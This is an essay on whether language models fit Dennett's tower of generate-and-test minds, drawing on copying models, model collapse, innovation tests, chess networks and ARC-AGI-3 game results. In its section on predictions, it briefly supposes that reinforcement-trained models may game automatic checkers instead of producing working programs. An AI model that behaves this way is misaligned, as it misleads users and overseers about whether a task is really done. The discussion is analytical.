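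Her reply explains where a model's first attempts at a proof come from, but it leaves out the scores. Reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that a checker accepted, and the web contains no record of which of this network's attempts those would be. The comparison with a library is also limited, because a library doesn't plan, or try out an answer and discard it. Shalizi denies outright that language models are planning systems, but Hanna and Ameisen's experiments found larger models doing a very small amount of planning, choosing *an* because *accountant* was coming.

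Shalizi retells a story from the memoirs of the AI pioneer Herbert Simon which suggests that a cultural technology can also be a problem-solver. In January 1956, Simon and Allen Newell had designed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but their computer had not arrived. So they wrote each part of the program on index cards and gave these to Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on a card when another part of the program called for it, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show that it can be hard to tell a social organisation from an information-processing system. But the Logic Theorist was also a program that searched for proofs. A social technology can therefore generate and test candidates, so showing that a language model is a cultural technology doesn't show that it isn't a problem-solver.

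Dennett saw AI systems as tools. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he wrote that he was less afraid of machines taking over than of people overestimating how much their new thinking tools understand and giving them authority too early. In a 2019 essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, he said that AI developers were making tools, not colleagues, and that the great danger was failing to see the difference. In a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, he attacked the use of AI to make "counterfeit people", systems that pass for human beings in conversation. Frankish reports that Dennett also approved of the chat-game argument, though he died before he saw the final version.

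These remarks are partly advice about what to build. Dennett thought that artificial agents with minds of their own were possible in principle but a bad idea in practice, so he can't have held that computer programs are inherently tools. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, a 2023 blog post whose writer corresponded with him, similarly interprets his view as allowing for machines that are conscious without being persons. This doesn't settle whether an agent that borrows a test and acts on its result is a Gregorian creature, but it does show that Dennett would have been slow to call it one.

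Frankish recommends treating models as extensions of their users' thinking that generate ideas and hypotheses for people to judge. A doctor might ask a model which diseases fit an odd set of symptoms, then order a blood test to rule one out. She is plainly Gregorian, and the model is part of her generator. If an AI agent orders the blood test itself, the division of labour between person and model is less clear.

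### Creatures that copy

A third, less flattering possibility is that language models resemble what Godfrey-Smith calls "mimetic" creatures, which take over behaviour that others found by trial and error. Dennett's tower has no separate place for them, because social learning comes in only at the top, with language. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is a mistake. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can learn by imitation, though neither is known for a rich social life, so copying looks more like a side branch from the Skinnerian level than an ability that depends on reaching the Popperian one. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that copying needs its own category, since ordinary associative learning, applied to what other animals do, may explain many cases.

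A mimetic creature takes an answer, while a Gregorian creature takes something that helps it find answers. A pupil who copies "408" from her neighbour has the right answer to one sum. If she copies the method of long multiplication, she can do sums that her neighbour has never seen.

Copying looks like an obvious advantage, since it saves the trouble of finding out. In 1989, the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that it may not leave a population any better off. Suppose that the right action is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, and that learning the right action by trial and error costs 3. Learners then always end up with 7. Copiers pay nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. Now suppose that the world changes in one generation out of ten, and that all the old behaviour is then wrong. If *p* is the share of copiers and *q* is the chance that a copier is right,

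*q* = 0.9 × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*], so *q* = 0.9(1 − *p*) / (1 − 0.9*p*).

The bracket is the chance that whoever the copier imitates was right, and 0.9 is the chance that the world has not changed since.

| Share of copiers | Copiers who are right | Copier's score | Learner's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 7 | 7.6 |
| 74% | 70% | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
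| 90% | 47% | 4.7 | 7 | 5.0 |

The first copiers do very well, because nearly everyone they imitate has learned the right action. Their success makes them more common, and they increasingly imitate each other. The average score rises for a while, reaching 7.6 when half the population copies, but copiers still outscore learners at that point, so they keep spreading. They stop spreading when they are right only 70% of the time, because they then score 7, the same as the learners. The average is then back at 7, where it was before anybody copied.

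The result holds only if the copying is blind. In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues described "critical" social learners, which copy first, check whether the copied action works, and learn for themselves only if it fails. In the example, they always end up right, and they lose 3 points for learning only in the one generation in ten when the world has changed. Their average score is 9.7 if checking loses them no points. Adding a test to the copying therefore raises everybody's average score by 2.7 points, whereas blind copying did not raise the population's average at all.

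A base model is fairly close to a blind copier. It learns what people tend to write, and a popular error can be easier to learn than an obscure truth. Godfrey-Smith also mentions a more sophisticated kind of imitation that copies only what seems to have worked for others. Developers aim at something like this when they select better text for pretraining or have a model imitate solutions that passed a check. During a session, an agent is a critical learner if it runs a command it learned in training and looks for another when that command fails.

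### When models copy models

Rogers's model suggests what could go wrong as language models learn from more text written by other language models. Suppose a software company renames a command. Programmers who try the old one find out at once, and some post the correction online. A language model trained before the change keeps recommending the old command, but the next one can learn the new command from those posts. If programmers get most of their answers from language models and stop posting, the next model has little to learn from except text that repeats the earlier model's mistake.

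Some evidence suggests that people do post less. María del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. Outdated answers also might not be corrected as they are in Rogers's model. There, copiers who fail have fewer offspring and so become rarer, but a chatbot that gives an outdated answer loses users only if they notice the error.

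Agents that test commands could take over the learners' role. But an agent's discovery usually stays in its context, and it helps later models only if someone stores it where developers will find it.

Even in a world that never changed, copying could go wrong because the copies are imperfect. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird, and a model has learned this proportion exactly. If it writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those sentences learns nothing about the bird and can't pass it on. Each generation can lose more rare things this way, while common ones are unlikely to disappear.

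In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported an experiment of this kind in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given the start of a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round.

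Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing all the data in each round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first one's. If each round's output joins the existing data instead, the error after *n* rounds is at most

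1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the error of the first. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the process goes on. Experiments with small language models and image generators gave a similar contrast.

Keeping all the old human text is a good reply to the prediction of collapse, because it preserves mentions of the rare bird. But it also keeps every page that recommends the old command, and nothing in the text shows that the command has changed, so it doesn't help with Rogers's problem.

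Another remedy is to test a model's output before training on it. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that selecting the better outputs with a verifier could prevent the decline, even if the verifier made mistakes. Reinforcement learning relies on the same principle. But checking for correctness does not protect variety. The trained networks in Yue and colleagues' experiments became more reliable but solved fewer different problems, which is also a loss of rare outputs.

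Farrell and colleagues expect a related effect on culture, because models are most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones. They think this could make people's work more uniform, but suggest that debate among several models with different perspectives could produce something more varied. Frankish worries that a model may pick up patterns that help it predict text but mean nothing to people, and that as more text comes from models, language could drift in directions that serve no human need. None of the experiments on collapse tests for this drift.

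### Can a copier find anything new?

The charge that models imitate without innovating goes back to experiments with children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked people, including children aged 3 to 7, and language models to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. Tracing the teapot works, while the ruler is no help even though it belongs with a compass. A second question asked which object went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler.

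| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this sort of innovation. The most striking support is the 8.9% score of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Guessing among three objects would give about 33%, so the model was favouring a wrong answer, presumably because it associated rulers with compasses.

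The best reason for doubt is GPT-4's score of 75.9% in the same table. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after text-davinci-003. It did clearly worse than the adults, but the gap between it and the children is less than twice the standard error implied by the published figures, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers couldn't tell whether GPT-4 improved because of training on images or because of human feedback. All these models are now more than three years old, so their scores are best treated as historical.

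A second task gives the models less opportunity to rely on what people have written. It uses a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Sometimes one block of the right kind is enough, and sometimes it takes two together. Four-year-olds who played with the box worked out which blocks mattered. Yiu and colleagues described the children's trials in words to several language models, which failed to work out the rule. The models' training text still interfered, since some of them cited the laboratory's own articles on blicket detectors in their answers.

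Later models did better. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could usually work out the rule when one block was enough, but had trouble when it took two. Adults have the same bias, and young children have less of it. The models may have picked up the bias from adults' writing. The researchers reduced it through explicit generate-and-test, by having a model list possible rules and then eliminate those that the evidence contradicted.

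Stronger evidence against the charge comes from systems that search for answers nobody knows. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the system uses promising versions as starting points for further changes. One task was to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using as few multiplications as possible. The mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

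No text contained the new multiplication method, so AlphaEvolve can't have copied it. Yiu and colleagues allow that imitation can produce some novelty, as when someone who has reached a shelf with a short ladder infers that a taller one will reach a higher shelf. The multiplication method is harder to explain this way, because many mathematicians had read the same literature for over fifty years without finding it. It is more natural to say that models supplied variants and an evaluator selected among them, which is how Dennett thinks all new design comes about.

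People supplied the evaluator, however. They decided that fewer multiplications would be better and wrote the code that counted them. This is why the system works well in some parts of mathematics and computing but has no obvious way to approach a question such as what makes a good novel.

The open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind are a harder test, and they show how easily one can mistake copying for discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them, but it had found them in papers that the keeper of the list didn't know about. The search was useful, but it produced no new solutions. Since then, mathematicians have credited AI systems with new proofs for a few of the Erdős problems, which a system that could only repeat known solutions would not have found. As with AlphaEvolve, people supplied the questions, and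 the answers could be judged by mathematical standards.

Human mathematicians usually inherit their questions and their standards of proof too, and Dennett would call them Gregorian for that reason. Borrowing the test therefore can't disqualify a model from the Gregorian level. The borrowing matters more for Gopnik's claim, because she asks for a different kind of innovation. She told Cowen that she would be impressed if models designed experiments that revealed something about the world that nobody around them knew. Cowen answered that they already do this in biology. She responded with her comparison to a child learning multiplication and did not take up his example. Such an experiment would still be generate-and-test, but the experimenter would have to decide what was worth finding out and then test the idea against the world instead of against a stored answer or a scoring program. A two-year-old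 does both when she bangs a spoon on an avocado to see what happens.

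## Reaching a level without the ones below it

A child is born with reflexes and learns from reward and punishment before she starts to talk, whereas a language model starts with language. In *Born at the Top*, Damon, a blogger that presents itself as an AI agent, asks whether the order of Dennett's levels is "constitutive or contingent". If it is constitutive, a system that skips the lower levels has only a hollow version of the top one. If it is contingent, evolution took the levels in order because it had no other route, and engineers may have found one. Damon thinks the order is partly constitutive. The question is a good one, although a system's own description is poor evidence of what it lacks.

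Whether a level of the tower rests on the ones below it depends on what "rests on" means. It could mean that the lower levels came first, that they were used to build the higher one, or that they are needed to run or maintain it. For example, a written recipe for tomato soup, which is a mind tool, may rest on tasting, a form of trial and reward, in some of these senses but not others.

- Order: people tasted food long before anyone wrote recipes.
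- Construction: whoever wrote this recipe got there by tasting a lot of bad soup.
- Operation: a cook who follows the recipe still tastes the soup and adds salt, so tasting is part of how the recipe works now.
- Upkeep: if tomatoes get sweeter over the years and nobody who tastes the soup corrects the recipe, it slowly stops producing good soup.

A lower level can be needed to build a higher one but not to run it. Masons need a wooden frame to build a stone arch, but the finished arch stands without it.

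A language model clearly violates the claim about order, because it learns from language before any of its outputs is rewarded. Whether it violates the claim about construction is harder to judge. A base model's grasp of long multiplication came from other people's trial and error, not the network's own, so the answer depends on whether the claim covers one system or its whole ancestry.

Whether a model needs the lower levels to operate at a higher one depends on the task. A model can multiply 17 by 24 in columns without trying anything out, and so can a person. But an agent that faces an unfamiliar fault in a program has to run the program and see what happens. Fixed weights don't decay, but they can become outdated, as when a company renames a command. A model can do without upkeep as long as the part of the world it deals with stays the same.

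Dennett's 1975 argument needs only the claim about construction, so a system that acquired the levels in a strange order would leave it untouched.

### What animals show about the order

Even in animals, the order is much looser than a tower suggests. Godfrey-Smith finds proper nesting at the bottom, where learning from reward seems to occur only alongside classical conditioning. But he sees no reason in principle why an animal couldn't learn from reward without classical conditioning. Conditioning may be so useful and so easy to evolve that no such animal exists. If so, this nesting reflects what evolves easily, which differs from what is easy to engineer.

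Above the Skinnerian level, Godfrey-Smith thinks the tower gives way to a network of paths that branch and sometimes rejoin. Bees can learn to pick the larger of two objects and then apply the rule to new sizes, even when the object most like the one they learned to choose is now the smaller one. They can also imitate and use something like a map, but they don't seem to have a rich notion of cause. Octopuses may imitate and make maps without using abstraction much. Tortoises and stingrays can imitate too, perhaps without either maps or abstraction. Godfrey-Smith treats these comparisons as tentative, because later work might find the missing abilities, or a single innovation behind several of the branches.

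Higher levels can also influence lower ones. He mentions a 2014 report by Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler that mice conditioned to fear an odour passed the fear to their offspring and grand-offspring through sperm. If the finding holds up, something an animal learned changed what its descendants inherited.

In a reply to the philosopher Eric Schliesser, Dennett (2018) thinks the principles people use to prune hypotheses before testing them are typically "home truths" they have picked up from parents, teachers or colleagues without noticing. So culture has supplied part of an adult's Popperian tester. This slightly strengthens the case for language models, because if people get some of their ability to reject bad ideas from what others have told them, a system trained on what others have written might get some of it the same way.

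#### Crows with tools

New Caledonian crows seem at first to have skipped a level. They make hooked tools in the wild, yet they failed the test modelled on wind and falling fruit, which two-year-old children passed. *Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) concludes that complex tool use isn't enough for this kind of causal insight to evolve, and that an animal can have one without the other.

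Making and using tools doesn't make the crows Gregorian, though. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a review of such cases, describes an experiment in which all the juvenile crows made and used tools, including some that had never met an adult crow or seen a person demonstrate. Those birds did not get toolmaking from a culture. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, different species come to use tools through fixed action patterns, individual learning or social learning, so tool use alone is very weak evidence of which level an animal is on.

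Researchers also dispute whether the crows lack the insight. Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015) replied that the conclusion was premature on both methodological and theoretical grounds. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* reports an experiment in which eight crows received pieces that were each too short to reach some food. Four of them fitted pieces together into a long enough tool without being trained to, and one went on to build tools from three and four pieces. Direct reinforcement can't account for this. The researchers suggest that the birds may have simulated the result, but call the underlying process opaque.

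Taylor (2020) still saw growing evidence, in a later review, that the species doesn't reason about causes it can't observe. Both sides could be right, since a crow can see that two sticks make a longer one without knowing about any hidden mechanism. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) had already warned in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* that a range of mechanisms could produce even the use of one tool to get another.

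Animals beyond the Skinnerian level got there by several routes, which removes the objection that language models' route is unnatural. The animal evidence also gives a reason not to infer a level from impressive behaviour.

### The transitions Dennett left out

Anyone who claims that the levels must come in order needs to explain what each contributes to the next. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck pointed out that it isn't obvious how gradual adjustments to existing traits could produce such different kinds of mind. Dennett agreed in his reply and admitted that he had "skimped" on how evolution got from Skinnerian to Popperian to Gregorian creatures. He offered a sketch to fill the gap but said it was not a worked-out theory.

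For the Popperian level, he suggests that the first inner tests were feelings. An animal about to act gets a faint good or bad feeling, based on how such actions have turned out before, and ranks its options accordingly. People still do this. Some thinkers, he says, reject any hypothesis that "smacks of teleology" on feeling alone, before any analysis. If this is right, Popperian testing depends on the Skinnerian machinery of reward to operate, as well as to be built in the first place.

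Dennett's account of the Gregorian level supports the opposite conclusion. He thinks people can really use words before they understand what words are and what they mean. Children start using words, gradually notice that they are doing so, and adjust what they mean by them to match what other people mean. This practice produces shared comprehension, both in the child and in the species. He thinks even a bias towards cooperation and joint attention didn't have to come first, since both could have evolved together with primitive imitation.

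This is more favorable to language models than one might expect from the tower. If understanding isn't an entry requirement, a system that begins by producing words it doesn't understand is only doing what a toddler does. But a toddler practises on people, who hand her the cup or don't, while a base model practises by predicting what comes next in a text. Dennett gives no reason in his reply to think that the model's kind of practice has the same effect.

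He also describes the four levels as something like "specs", which state what a mind has to do and only hint at how to build it. Evolution had to discover the task and the solution together, whereas an intelligent designer knows the task in advance. Read this way, a designer can meet each level's specification by any method that works.

### Work that other people did

Defenders of the tower usually argue that people did the work of the lower levels for language models, so the models didn't really skip them. *Evolutions Building Evolutions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the more general claim that every directed search was built by the products of earlier and usually less directed searches. For example, natural selection built brains that learn from reward, and those brains made it possible for ideas to compete and spread.

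Applied to language models, the argument is that people have tried a great many things and written down much of what they learned. Pretraining stores some of this in the weights. Somebody once mixed bleach with ammonia and got hurt, and others wrote warnings. A model can now pass on the warning without ever having tried the mixture. On this argument, the lineage of people, texts and networks went through the lower levels of the tower, even though the network itself did not.

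This argument fits Dennett's claim about construction, but it is almost too easy to defend, because whatever a language model can do, there will be some trial and error somewhere in its ancestry. The argument is informative only if it includes an account of which work the text contains and which it leaves out. It also applies only to how a system is built, not to how it operates. The LessWrong essay describes a hypothetical future AI system able to "kick away the ladder" of the processes that made it, and a system can do that only if it doesn't need those processes to operate.

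One objection is that people mostly write down results. A soup recipe leaves out the failed batches, and a textbook proof leaves out the weeks of failed attempts. On this view, a language model gets the products of the lower levels without the processes that produced them, and is stuck when those products don't cover a problem.

This might be wrong in two ways. Some records do show the process, such as laboratory notebooks, the edit history of a program, or a forum thread in which somebody tries six fixes for a broken printer. And a learner that has to reproduce enough results may reconstruct part of the process, because that is easier than memorising every result. Researchers have tested both possibilities on small systems that don't use language.

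### Copying a learner instead of an expert

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to imitate the whole course of another system's learning. One of their tasks, Dark Room, takes place on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent starts in the centre and has 20 steps to find a goal. It observes its own coordinates but not the goal's. It receives a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The goal stays in the same place across attempts, so an agent can do better by remembering earlier ones.

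The researchers first had an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn many such tasks separately, each from scratch. They saved everything it did, from the first aimless steps to the polished performance at the end, and collected 2,000 of these histories for each kind of grid task. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in them by minimising

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

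where *a*ₜ is the action the original learner took, *o*ₜ is what it observed at that moment, and *h*ₜ₋₁ is its earlier history, including rewards. This is the pretraining penalty with actions in place of words. The transformer never acted during its training, and no reward for anything it did ever changed its weights.

Afterwards, with its weights fixed, the network explored rooms with new goals, used the rewards in its context to work out where each goal was, and improved from one attempt to the next. Being trained only to predict what a trial-and-reward learner would do had taught it to learn by trial and reward within its context.

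The most important comparison is with a network trained the same way, but only on experts' records. In most settings, that network failed to explore or to learn. The reason is easy to see in Dark Room, where an expert that already knows the goal is in the top left corner walks straight there in eight steps. Its record contains no examples of what to do when you don't know where the goal is. A beginner's record consists almost entirely of such examples.

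In another test, the researchers filled each network's context with the record of a partly trained agent. The network that had copied experts kept playing at about that agent's level, while the network that had copied learners kept improving until it was optimal or close to it. To learn well, the second network needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts, which makes sense, since improvement isn't visible in a single attempt.

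In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Each could be in any of 81 places, which gives 6,561 combinations. The network had seen fewer than 2,000 of them and still performed almost optimally on tasks that were mostly new, so it was not just remembering rooms.

The network also needed fewer attempts to learn than the algorithm it had copied. Part of the reason is that the original ran many agents in parallel, so each agent's record showed fast progress. But when Laskin and colleagues took the history of a single agent and kept only every tenth attempt, the network again learned faster than its source, because it imitated the quicker improvement in the edited record. The original algorithm eventually reached a slightly higher score.

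So a system can reach something like the Skinnerian level by learning from what was produced at that level. The stored-work argument still holds, because the original algorithm had already done the trial and error thousands of times. But the result also partly supports the objection, since records of finished expertise were not enough.

How far this carries over to language models depends on how much of their training text resembles a learner's history. Probably not much of it does, at least not with every attempt and reward in order. The bandit experiments are consistent with this, since Gemma hadn't picked up the habit of exploring from ordinary text but could learn it from an exploration algorithm's records.

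### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on only the results of a chess engine's searches. The data came from 10 million human games on Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, the engine Stockfish 16 searched ahead for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million weights learned to predict the estimate from the position and the move, without seeing any of the lines Stockfish had considered.

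The surrounding program has the network rate every legal move and plays the one rated highest. The system reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

| Player | Searches ahead while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
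|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, position-judging network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The tournament ratings come from games between programs and aren't comparable with the 2895 rating. In the tournament, the copy is rated 412 points below the engine it copied. By the standard rating formula, it would score about 9% of the points in a match against that engine. Leela, a separate engine, drops by 440 points or more without its search. Copying the results of search therefore produces surprisingly strong play, but the best play still depends on searching during the game.

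Some of the gap may be due to this particular network. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a transformer built for playing strength, with several adaptations to chess. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it about the size of their own network play better while using less computation. In one position, the Leela transformer found the long king march up the board that grandmaster Nigel Short had made famous.

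"Without search" also needs a qualification, because the program lists every legal move, the network predicts how well each would turn out, and the program drops all but one. That is generate-and-test one move deep. The system comes close to meeting even the strict Popperian condition, but it has no explicit step for working out the opponent's reply. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name the best move directly, with no candidates to compare. In tests with a small network, this version solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while the version that rated every move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, however, because rating every move gives the network about 30 times as many examples.

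The copy's oddest weakness was that it could fail to finish a game it was already winning. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded a 100% chance of winning whether the mate would take three moves or five, so the network rated both moves the same. It also had no memory of what it had been planning a move earlier, so it could keep switching from one mate to another until it threw away the win. To fix this, the researchers had the program play Stockfish's preferred move among the network's top five whenever the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The network had learned from Stockfish that these positions were won, but it still needed a search engine to plan the win.

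Ruoss and colleagues add that this kind of training, unlike self-play, is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network trained only on the results of search might still learn to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that proposes moves for Leela, which has 109 million weights and picks a move in a single pass. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't, since those were the most likely to require looking ahead.

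In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then mates on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the mate, it should represent something about h4 before anyone has moved. This is fairly easy to check because Leela keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board. The researchers made a copy of the board and added or removed a piece so that the best move changed. They then copied the activity for one square from the altered board into the network's calculation for the original.

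When they did this late in the calculation to the square of the player's *next* move, such as h4, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, which would turn a 50% probability into 13%. The log odds fell by an average of 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%, when they did it to the most influential of the squares not involved in the first move, the next move or the alteration. A simple probe could also read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. About 1.5 million numbers control how information moves between squares, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. That number controlled how much information moved from the square of the next move to the square of the first.

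Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they picked puzzles in which it was likely to. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How it does so varies a great deal from position to position.

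Leela's training makes this relevant to the objection about products and processes. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the engine plays against itself using a search program, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each move. So this network too learns to copy the results of searching, and it has rebuilt some of the process to do so. This shows that a network trained to copy the products of a process can sometimes learn part of the process as well, though it doesn't show that Ruoss and colleagues' network did, since the two differ in design and training.

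Leela also reverses the order of the tower. People wrote the search program, so the engine could test moves before playing them even when its network had learned nothing, and the results of those tests then trained the network. An animal couldn't easily start this way, because it would first need a reasonable model of the world. Leela's programmers could give it a perfect model of chess by coding in the rules.

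A network can look ahead without the result governing its choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues read off which move Leela's network favoured at each stage of its calculation. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, it favoured the right move partway through and then abandoned it. It was looking ahead normally in these positions, by the tests that Jenner and colleagues used. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network settled on a quiet move instead. When the researchers pushed its internal activity away from a preference for safety, it recovered 71.7% of the solutions. The network resembles Dennett's thinkers who reject a hypothesis by its smell, except that it had already done the analysis.

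Chess can't show whether a copied ability needs upkeep, because its rules never change. One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They trained networks on records of a ten-button bandit problem in which the rewards were usually behind the odd-numbered buttons, then tested them with the rewards usually behind the even-numbered ones. The network that had copied a learning algorithm adapted and did nearly as well as the algorithm itself, while the one that had copied an expert did badly.

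## What the tower predicts, and what has been observed

In the experiment with odd and even buttons, what each network had copied predicted how well it performed when the rewards moved. Dennett's tower ought to support similar predictions about language models. A missing or weak level should cause a specific kind of failure.

If a model has no Skinnerian level and learned everything it can do from the written record, it should explore badly on problems the record doesn't cover, because it has learned what people found but not how to find things. Anything it works out by trial and error should be lost when its context ends. It should also have no goals of its own, since a Skinnerian creature's goals come from its built-in rewards.

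If reinforcement learning did supply the level, a different kind of failure should appear. Trial and reward keeps whatever behavior scored well, even if the trainer intended something else. A model that got high scores by satisfying an automatic checker may therefore keep satisfying checkers even when a user wants a working program.

A weak Popperian level should lead to mistakes that a quick preview would have caught, such as walking into a wall the model has already noticed. If a model mainly copies, it should treat new things as if they were familiar.

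### Games without instructions

A task described in words usually includes some knowledge from the written record. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, avoids most of this. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, can use up to five keys and an undo key, and can click any cell. The player is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and the designers tried to make each one unlike existing video games and unlike the others.

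In one game, one key turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. The player has to discover both the controls and the goal by pressing keys. Each game has several stages, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in the earlier ones.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a stage in *h* moves and the system takes *a*, it scores

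min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A system that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%, at which point the test stops the run. Later stages count for more. In a game with five stages, the first counts for a fifteenth of the total, so a system that solved only the first stage of each such game, as efficiently as people do, would score about 6.7%.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Foundation says humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

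The next models did no better, and their recorded games show some of the reasons. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays, using AI coding tools for a first pass and people to check the findings. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified what both keys did by its sixth move, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. One would expect this failure from a weak Popperian level. Both models also repeatedly mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves applying those games' rules, as one would expect of a copier.

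The third common failure is harder to place on the tower. Opus 4.7 won the first stage of one game in 37 moves while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The stage was easy enough to win that way. The second stage required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking the targets and never recovered. It did learn from winning, which a creature with no Skinnerian level could not have done, but it learned the wrong thing, much like Skinner's pigeons.

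### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The comparison with March isn't quite fair, because the testers changed their standard prompt around the beginning of June and didn't retest the earlier models. The new prompt invites models to carry notes from one turn to the next, as ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports. But Opus 4.8 seems to have had the new prompt and still scored only 1.5%, so most of the rise probably comes from the models.

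The prediction that language models explore badly in situations the human record doesn't cover was therefore about right in March but wrong by September, at least for games like these. With its best setup and highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of stages, and about half as many on average.

Someone who thinks that models have no Skinnerian level could reply that the record by then included games like these, because developers can generate any number of similar ones and train on them. The Foundation suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. But a model that practised on such games and kept what scored well would have a Skinnerian level. Someone making this reply could still hold that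 a system which only reads will explore badly, but would have to concede that Astra isn't such a system.

The games are also much tidier than most of the world, with fixed rules, definite goals, and moves that always have the same effect in the same situation. ARC Prize says that the games don't capture the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

#### The same model with a better memory

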